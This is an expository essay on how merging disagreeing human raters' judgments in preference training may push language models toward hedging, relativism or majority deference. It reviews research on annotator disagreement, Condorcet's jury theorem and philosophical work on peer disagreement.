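# How averaging the judgments of disagreeing human raters shapes a language model's stance on truth

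## From rater judgments to a model's stance on truth

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, and its developers tune it partly on human opinion. They show people, usually called raters or annotators, several answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Raters often disagree, but training mostly uses one verdict per comparison, so developers merge the judgments by taking a vote, averaging them, or pooling them all in one dataset. "Averaging" is a loose name for all three methods. Averaging might teach a model to hedge, to treat claims as true only for some people, or to side with the majority, or it might do none of these things.

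Suppose five raters compare three answers to the prompt "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" The first answer is yes, because employers hire fewer people when labour costs more. The second is no, because employers absorb the cost through higher prices and lower staff turnover. The third is a hedge that the effect depends on the size of the rise and on the local labour market, and that economists disagree. Two raters prefer "yes", two prefer "no" and one prefers the hedge. Averaging combines the raters' judgments about each answer, not the answers themselves, so "yes" and "no" do not automatically average to "maybe". Training will favour the hedge only if the hedge itself gets a high score, which depends on the details of the process.

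### How a model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Pretraining text covers most sides of most arguments, so a pretrained model could produce any of the three minimum-wage answers.

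Next, developers train the model to imitate good answers to prompts, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for this and the following steps with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The contractors then ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded a preference comparison for every pair of answers in it. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown. The answers may all be wrong or all be right. Each comparison records a judgment of overall merit, in which raters weigh truth against clarity, tone and length.

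Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single numerical score. They fit the scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the optimisation stage, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels, so the reward model extended any effects of merging the raters' judgments to questions that no rater had seen.

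A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward model implicitly, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. DPO therefore has the same problem with disagreeing raters.

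Training recipes in 2026 are longer than this. Lambert describes many rounds of training, reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, specialist models whose skills developers distil into a final one, and a mix of human and AI-generated preferences, in proportions that the leading laboratories do not publish. Human comparisons are therefore one influence among several. Lambert also says preference training is largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Hedging is partly a matter of style, so raters' judgments plausibly affect it.

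### Where several judgments become one

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats merging the raters' judgments as a separate step before they reach the reward model. Coyne notes that developers can pass on either the verdict alone or the share of raters who gave it. In practice, there are three common ways to do this.

Under a majority rule, developers treat the most common label as the truth and discard the others. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes this among strategies that treat disagreement as noise. The rule can improve label quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But when more than one answer is acceptable, the rule can discard good answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian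 participants to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three participants and three answers for each of 107 prompts. The three answers were meant to agree, disagree and strike a balance, though they did not always do so. On 79% of the prompts, a single-winner rule would discard at least one other answer that a majority had accepted. However, participants accepted answers in 65% of their judgments, and if they had done so at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The result shows that a single winner hides other acceptable answers, but it is much weaker evidence on whether those answers reflect distinct viewpoints.

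Averaging raters' scores can produce a judgment that none of them made. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five raters scored how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The developers kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the item if those scores were more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. If two raters slightly prefer answer B (+1 each) and one slightly prefers answer A (−1), the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the dataset records a tie.

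When judgments are pooled, nobody merges them by hand. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each labeled by only one of roughly 40 contractors, to save money, and a single reward model was trained on all the labels. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so another contractor would have reversed many of those labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the judgment but isn't given to the reward model. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, and nothing in the data shows that a minority badly needed them. The paper also proves that fitting one set of scores to such pooled judgments is equivalent to a voting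 rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often, on average, they beat the others.

All three routes usually end in one number per answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this number doesn't show whether the raters disagreed. A middling score may mean that every rater found the answer mediocre, or that half liked it and half did not.

### What counts as a stance

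An epistemic stance is how a model's answers treat a claim, whether as true, false, uncertain, a matter of perspective, or settled by what most people think. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) defines a stance more formally as a probability distribution over moves such as suspending judgment, disputing, demanding evidence and deferring to authority. This definition is useful because it treats a stance as a pattern over many answers, which a single cautious answer cannot reveal.

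Several stances sound alike but commit the speaker to different things. In the table, every answer except the last responds to the minimum-wage prompt. The last responds to a different prompt because false balance requires a question on which the evidence favours one side.

| Stance | How it treats the claim | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | States a confidence that matches how often such claims turn out true | "A small rise probably costs few jobs; I would put that at 70%." |
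| Hedging | Qualifies the answer with caveats, doubts or opposing views | "It may cost some jobs, though a lot depends on circumstances." |
| Neutrality | Declines to endorse a side, without implying that no side is right | "Here is the best evidence each way; I will leave the verdict to you." |
| Relativism | Makes truth depend on a person, culture or framework | "It is true for employers and false for workers, and there is no further fact." |
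| Consensus deference | Gives the majority's answer because it is the majority's | "Most people think it does, so yes." |
| False balance | Presents two sides as equal when the evidence favours one | "Researchers are evenly split on whether smoking causes lung cancer." |

Hedging is the easiest of these to measure. The scale in *Clash of Languages* (2026) runs from 1, a direct argument with no caveats, to 5, an answer so qualified that a reader can hardly find its position. Such a score measures wording, which may have little to do with how sure the model is. The linguist George Lakoff studied hedges in the 1970s as devices that make a category fuzzier or sharper, and in human speech they signal how far a speaker stands behind a statement. Research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that models hedge often, but that their hedges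 do not reliably track their internal confidence. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper mismatch in QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. QwQ-32B hedged more than the other models in the comparison, with 3.91 hedges per hundred words, yet it committed to a verdict earliest, judged by the meaning of its reasoning, and checked that verdict least.

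To distinguish neutrality from hedged opinion, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) codes answers sentence by sentence. "Some economists find small effects" reports other people's views, while "I think the effect is probably small" expresses the model's own view, despite the two hedges. Neutral answers consist mostly of reports, which can be detailed or nearly empty. When Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared two AI graders, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them said only that the issue is complex and that people differ. Claude gave the same pairs lower marks. Capable graders can therefore disagree about whether a non-answer is neutral, so a study's count of neutral answers depends partly on which grader it uses.

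### Four kinds of question

A hedge is a fault in reply to some questions but not others. An example is the stock hedge "There is no single answer; it depends", given in reply to four prompts.

For a settled fact it is an error. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed the variables, and offered several possibilities. The pumpkin, the researchers noted, would most likely explode. (GPT-3, the untuned predecessor, had answered that pumpkins are strong magnets, so the hedge was still an improvement.)

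The minimum-wage prompt is an open empirical question. There is a true answer about how a given rise affects employment, but the evidence is incomplete. "It depends" is accurate but nearly useless unless the answer also says what the effect depends on and which way the evidence leans. A model should aim for calibrated uncertainty on questions of this type.

An ambiguous question is different, because each of its readings may have a definite answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. The best reply is "It depends what you mean", followed by the two dates, and this does not imply that truth is relative.

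Lambert contrasts a factual question, who the president is, with a question of value, which of two poems about a goldfish is better. Coyne divides questions of value further. Some depend on a community's standards, such as whether it is offensive to reproduce the offensive words of a popular song. Saying that this would offend one audience but not another is then simply a report about the two audiences. On other questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, and these are where neutrality is easiest to defend.

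A reader can't tell from a split among raters which kind of question they were judging. Raters may disagree about a settled fact because it has become political. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but people who agree on it may still disagree about whether a chatbot should state it.

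### The hypothesis as three claims

The suspicion that averaging makes models "implicitly relativist" combines three claims that could each be true or false independently. "Implicit" means that the stance shows in a model's behaviour, whether or not the model holds beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues similarly measured whether InstructGPT's statements were true because they could not infer what it believed.

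The hardest claim about relativism to establish is that merged judgments lead a model to treat truth as relative to persons or cultures, because a relativist and someone who is merely being neutral could equally say "people see this differently". A follow-up question can distinguish the two. If a model calls an empirical question contested but then affirms that one side could be right regardless of what anyone thinks, that is evidence against the claim. It would also be evidence against the claim if a training comparison found that merged labels produced no more relativist answers than labels on which all the raters had agreed.

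The claim about hedging is that averaging adds caveats, especially where raters disagree. The claim would be weaker if models hedged just as much on prompts where raters agreed, or gave unqualified answers where they disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) hypothesizes that averaging has this second effect, making models overconfident where confidence is least warranted, but the hypothesis has not been tested on reward models. Hedging can also have causes other than averaging. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the pumpkin answer came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. A single rater who followed those instructions could have taught the model the same habit.

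The remaining claim, consensus deference, has a weak and a strong reading. In the weak reading, a model states the view of most of its raters as plain fact, without mentioning how many people hold it. Retraining the model on raters with a different majority view would test this, and an unchanged answer would count against it. In the strong reading, a model gives an answer because most people hold it. Its answer should then change when the prompt describes a different majority but leaves the evidence the same. If the answer stays with the evidence, the claim fails. A model that flatly states the majority's verdict when raters split 60 to 40 is not hedging, so an observation that supports either deference or hedging will often count against the other.

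## Why raters disagree and what is lost when their labels are merged

Two raters may choose different answers because they disagree about the facts, because one misread the question, or because one prefers shorter answers. Once developers merge the labels, these cases look the same. A model can learn something about truth from the merging only if raters often disagree about truth, and they seem to do so rarely in ordinary preference data.

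### From error to information

Researchers who collect labels for machine learning traditionally assumed that every item has one correct label, the "gold label" or "ground truth". They took a majority vote and blamed disagreement on careless raters or unclear instructions. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged this practice with experiments on medical text. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expresses between two terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence mentioned that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this one because it implies a relation without clearly stating it. A majority vote would discard that information. The pattern of disagreement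 stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, far more than the three to five typical of preference datasets.

Aroyo and Welty drew a much larger conclusion, that truth is "entirely relative" everywhere except in mathematics and depends mostly on what people agree about. Their experiments don't support this relativism. The workers disagreed about what a sentence expresses, but nobody disputed that antibiotics treat typhus. In another case, medical experts marked a causal link between haemophilia and a joint disease because they knew the link was real, although the sentence said only that a physician had identified a relationship. Lay workers read the sentence literally and marked no link, so the two groups could produce different labels even while agreeing completely about the medicine.

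Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement between raters is just noise. They showed about 500 pairs of sentences to 50 raters each and asked how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should scatter around a single value. They fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the rest. Most pairs had one cluster of ratings, but 20% had a sizeable second one. For example, raters split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The average rating for such a pair falls between the two clusters and may match almost no rater's view.

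Ratings varied more when raters had the context of a whole paragraph than when they saw single words, although longer texts also require more attention, which makes careless ratings more likely.

Raters who split on a label may each be quite sure of their answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that 83% of responses contained just one label, even though raters could choose several, so much of the variation came from people with clear but different judgments. A model that treated such a split as uncertainty would express a doubt that few of the raters had. Matching labels can also hide differences in interpretation. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of the items in the same dataset, raters gave the same label but understood the text differently.

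On some tasks, raters' own beliefs predict their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs on a standard questionnaire, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech was harmful found the same posts more racist (a correlation of 0.53). A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction. An average of such ratings therefore depends on who the developers recruit.

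*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters and keeps "error" for things like slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right, when often several labels are correct. Two raters can both be right without truth being relative to the rater, because they may be answering different questions.

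Later work turned the idea into methods. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from estimating one hidden true label per item, along with each rater's error rate, to predicting what each rater would say or the full spread of labels. They also warn against treating a rater's demographic group as a stand-in for opinions. Group membership helps explain ratings of toxic language, but it does not consistently explain ratings of sentiment or word similarity. Everyday practice has changed less than the research. After reviewing papers published in seven venues between 2020 and 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue that the "ground truth" approach still treats disagreement as technical noise.

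### What raters disagree about when they compare answers

Most of this research concerned labels for short texts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about the preference comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been released only with merged judgments. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers, four raters compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

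A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's developers had removed pairs with high disagreement from the original public release, so models trained on that release could not learn from them.

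To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset.

| Cause | What the raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
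| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether an answer contains a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline or push back | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern should limit the answer | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
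| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity is the largest category of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which asks the model to imitate database software, is underspecified. One answer described itself in character and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are sensible ways to follow the request.

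None of the ten categories covers disputes over contested claims. The closest is errors, where raters differ over whether a mistake exists or how much it matters. Some contested claims appear among the refusals. For example, one user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other rejected the premise. But these cases are a minority of the sample, and raters may have preferred one answer for its tone.

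Zhang and colleagues estimate that matters such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements in the preference data they studied. This limits how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data can be put down to contested truth. The samples were small, with 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to test them, and the researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). The prompts came mostly from real conversations with chatbots, so a dataset about politics or disputed science would probably give different results.

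Disagreements about style could still affect hedging. Caveats make an answer longer, so a rater who likes short answers may vote against a caveat and one who likes thorough answers may vote for it, without either judging whether it is warranted. Both preferences still affect the merged label used in training. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models tend to score one answer clearly higher even when raters were divided.

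### When several answers are acceptable

Raters must choose in a comparison, so it can produce a winner even when they would have accepted either answer. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues avoided this by letting participants accept or reject each answer independently. Its main finding was that picking one winner would discard another majority-accepted answer on 79% of the prompts, but that figure is close to what chance would produce. The result of a stricter test was also close to chance, with all three raters accepting at least two answers on 21.5% of the prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

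The study also shows how a winner-takes-all rule distorts the apparent support for each kind of answer. Under this rule, answer A (meant to agree with the prompt) won 57 prompts, B (meant to disagree) won 36 and C (meant to strike a balance) won 14. Yet majorities accepted the three about equally often, on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. The rule discarded 80% of the individual acceptances that C received. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, but the rule kept only the practical answer.

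If C was really the balanced answer, merging worked against balance here, which would count against the idea that merging always favours hedging. But the evidence is weak. On sensitive topics, the answers sometimes converged on a cautious position whatever stance the researchers had assigned. Also, with only three raters per prompt, no answer had a unique lead on 44 of the 107 prompts. An arbitrary rule broke those ties and may account for much of A's advantage.

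The paper's example about Malaysian independence shows what a merged label can lose. Suppose three raters see the question "When did Malaysia become independent?" and the answers "1957" and "1963". Two are thinking of the Federation of Malaya and prefer 1957. The third, from Sabah, is thinking of the formation of Malaysia and prefers 1963. A majority vote marks 1957 as right and 1963 as wrong. Training on this label penalises a date that is correct for one of the two events, and the label doesn't record that the question had two readings.

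The raters disagree because the question is ambiguous, not because truth is relative. If it is restated as "When did the Federation of Malaya become independent?", all three can agree on 1957, wherever they come from. If truth varied with the rater's background, a more precise question would not remove the disagreement.

Chua and colleagues' study is too small to show how common such cases are, because only 20 of the 44 people they selected remained in the final sample. They also assigned prompts at random, so a question about Sabah might go to three people with no connection to the place. Their agreement would hide a reading that local people would have noticed.

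### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some raters may not have a definite view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, asked ten participants to repeat some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate was no higher than the 73% at which the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another. The study was small and the tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that some apparent disagreement between raters comes from raters' own inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite an earlier study that found inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

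A repeat rate of 68% can arise in different ways. Perhaps each person leans towards one answer and chooses it 80% of the time, so two independent choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or perhaps people have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the first case, collecting more judgments would reveal the lean. In the second, people have no preference on about two thirds of the pairs, and more judgments would only make a random result look more reliable.

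Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters' labels reflect real opinions before deciding how to merge them. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random responses, called "non-attitudes". People without an opinion still answer, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

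To look for the same problem in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot answers, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), US raters scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for near-duplicate items rated by the same person and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is uncertain. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, so in the others the rater may have noticed a real difference. A check on a much larger pool of pairs also gave a higher rate, about 55%.

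The clearest evidence comes from 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. In one, a person scored a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as "constructed preferences", judgments people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The reply could seem suitably balanced or evasive, so the same person may reward neutrality one day and mark it down another. The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

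Wording also affects a rater's scores. Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms made essentially the same request in different words, and the same rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the merged result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict of harmful or not harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Raters below the median ratio also judged prompts 13 points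 more harmful on average, so the filtering made the verdicts stricter as well as supposedly more reliable.

This is good evidence that merged labels depend on who stays in the pool, but weaker evidence that the excluded raters had no real opinions. A theme can include both mild and dangerous prompts, and a careful rater who distinguishes them will also have a high ratio. In the detailed simulation, which drew five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Some of these changes may come from the smaller pool, and the simulation did not include random halves for comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

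Repeating questions to the same rater also doesn't show whether raters interpret the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be consistent while they judge different things. Finding that out requires asking raters how they understood the instructions.

### What a merged label hides

Different causes of disagreement require different checks, and a merged label does not show which check to use. Many real comparisons involve more than one cause.

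| Cause | Example | What the merged label hides | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Some raters miss a mistake in a fluent answer | That the winning votes may come from people who missed the mistake | Check the answer against a reliable source |
| Ambiguity | Malaysian independence in 1957 or 1963 | That each reading of the question has its own true answer | Restate the question more precisely |
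| Taste | A long or a short answer about necklaces | That different users want different answers | See whether a rater has the same taste across topics |
| Values | Ratings of racist posts that vary with views on hate speech | Whose values decided the result | Compare raters who hold different views |
| Factual dispute | Whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs | What evidence each side has | Ask for reasons and examine the evidence |
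| No settled opinion | The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | That the rater might choose differently next time | Ask the same person again later |

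## When a majority of raters is evidence of truth

Siding with the majority is sometimes a good way to reach the truth. The standard account of when it works is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. A model that learns the majority view of a group of raters will usually learn something true if the theorem's conditions hold for that group, but otherwise it may learn only what is popular.

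### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct regardless of how the group votes. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Condorcet's theorem states that the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up correct.

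If each of three voters is right with probability *p*, the probability that all three or exactly two are right, and so that the majority is right, is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 60%, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. The probability rises to 68% for five voters and 98% for 101. Preference datasets typically have between one and five raters per item, so even under ideal conditions a vote among them is only modestly more accurate than a single rater.

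When each voter is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Raters could be wrong more often than right when a question involves a common misconception, or when the wrong answer is better written.

The theorem also assumes that all raters are equally likely to be right. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so the developers would get more correct answers by asking the expert alone.

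### Errors that raters share

Raters who never see each other's votes can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because the voters may share evidence or a way of thinking, or even sit in the same hot room. If several raters check a claim against the same misleading web page, they are more likely to be wrong together.

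For example, suppose three quarters of the questions are straightforward and each rater gets these right 70% of the time. The other quarter are misleading, and each rater gets these right only 30% of the time. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall. But the majority of a very large group will be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 75%.

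| Raters | 1 rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| Each right 60% overall, but with shared errors on misleading questions | 60% | 64% | 67% | 75% |

Adding raters cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. With three or five raters, shared errors make little difference because the vote is only slightly better than one rater's judgment. They matter much more for a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, which can learn a mistake that most raters make.

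Some ways of managing raters make their judgments less independent. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also makes agreement between two contractors weaker evidence that they are right, since both may be following the same guidance.

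In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that people of his generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. If a hundred students hold a view because their teacher does, their agreement adds little to the evidence of the teacher's own opinion. Kelly warns that people who overlook this dependence will be too quick to suspend judgment when opinion is split, and too quick to defer to the majority when it is not. A model could make the same mistakes by hedging without good reason or deferring too readily to consensus.

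### Averaging confidence and pooling evidence

Independence also determines whether it makes sense to average people's confidence. Suppose ten people start out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each then examines some evidence and ends up 70% confident that it is true. Their average confidence is 70%.

If ten people each think a claim is 70% likely to be true, and each has separate, independent evidence, then their average of 70% is much too cautious. Starting from even odds, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all ten together give (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%. Averaging gives only 70% because it treats ten bodies of evidence as one. But if all ten people read the same report, there is only one body of evidence, and 70% is the right answer.

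Averaging judgments and pooling evidence can give the same answer. If one person's evidence favours a claim by 7 to 3 and another's independent evidence counts against it by the same margin, both methods give 50%. Averaging produces too much hedging when independent pieces of evidence mostly point the same way.

This reasoning applies to training only by analogy, because raters who compare two answers don't report probabilities. A rater who prefers the "yes" answer on whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs may simply have found it clearer. Still, the analogy gives a reason not to treat the share of votes as a level of confidence. Suppose ten independent raters judge whether a claim is true, starting from even odds, and split 7 to 3. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance is over 99%. A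 model that expressed 70% confidence would be too cautious in both cases, but if the raters share errors, 70% could be too confident.

### Three accounts of what raters contribute

Condorcet's theorem treats a vote as evidence of the truth, but developers may want something else from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which call for different ways of choosing them and combining their judgments.

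On the extension account, raters judge new cases on the designers' behalf, as the designers would, and the designers can overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Coyne treats InstructGPT as an example because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. A majority of such raters is evidence of what the designers think, so it is only as reliable a guide to the truth as the designers' own judgment.

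On the evidence account, raters give the designers new information. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's standards, such as whether its members find a song lyric offensive. Coyne's example is the early work of Anthropic's researchers in 2022. They let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not remove raters for disagreeing, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But they also discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel, which Coyne says diluted the raters' judgments with the researchers' own.

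On the authority account, raters have some right to decide how a model behaves, whether or not their judgments are evidence of a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which gets its authority from being a random or representative sample of the public and from the developers' consent to be bound by its decisions.

| Role of raters | Whom to choose | How to merge their judgments | Where it is plausible |
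|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | One verdict is usually enough, since disagreement is noise | Style, such as an excited or neutral tone |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | One verdict is usually enough | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the share of votes, since the division of opinion is the finding | Whether a lyric is offensive |
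| Authority | A random, representative sample | Majority rule is a starting point, but fairness may require more weight for minorities | Whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy |

The authority account is easy to confuse with relativism. In Coyne's example of the 2020 US presidential election, a representative panel might have the right to decide that a model should not name the winner, but its vote could not change who won.

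Coyne argues that developers cannot select raters for agreeing with them and then claim that the raters have independent authority. Raters can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because a fair process chose the jurors.

Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne observes that they might not have known whose standards to apply. If one rater follows company policy, another a personal view and a third the community's standards, they are answering different questions, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply to their majority.

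Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate dimensions, such as accuracy and tone, and choosing raters and a merging rule for each. This would make it clearer which votes are evidence of truth. It would cost more, and developers would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone, which Coyne leaves open.

### What disagreement gives people reason to believe

Raters' judgments may conflict even if they are good evidence. Philosophers have studied what people should believe in such cases by imagining disagreements between "epistemic peers", roughly people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

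Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the conciliatory view that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. In his example, two equally good judges watch a close horse race. One becomes confident that horse A won, and the other that horse B won. Elga argues that each should now think both are equally likely to be right. Suppose one judge could reasonably stay 70% confident of being right in every such dispute. Elga considers it absurd that, after many races, this judge could conclude without checking any results that the other had made most of the mistakes and was therefore worse at judging races.

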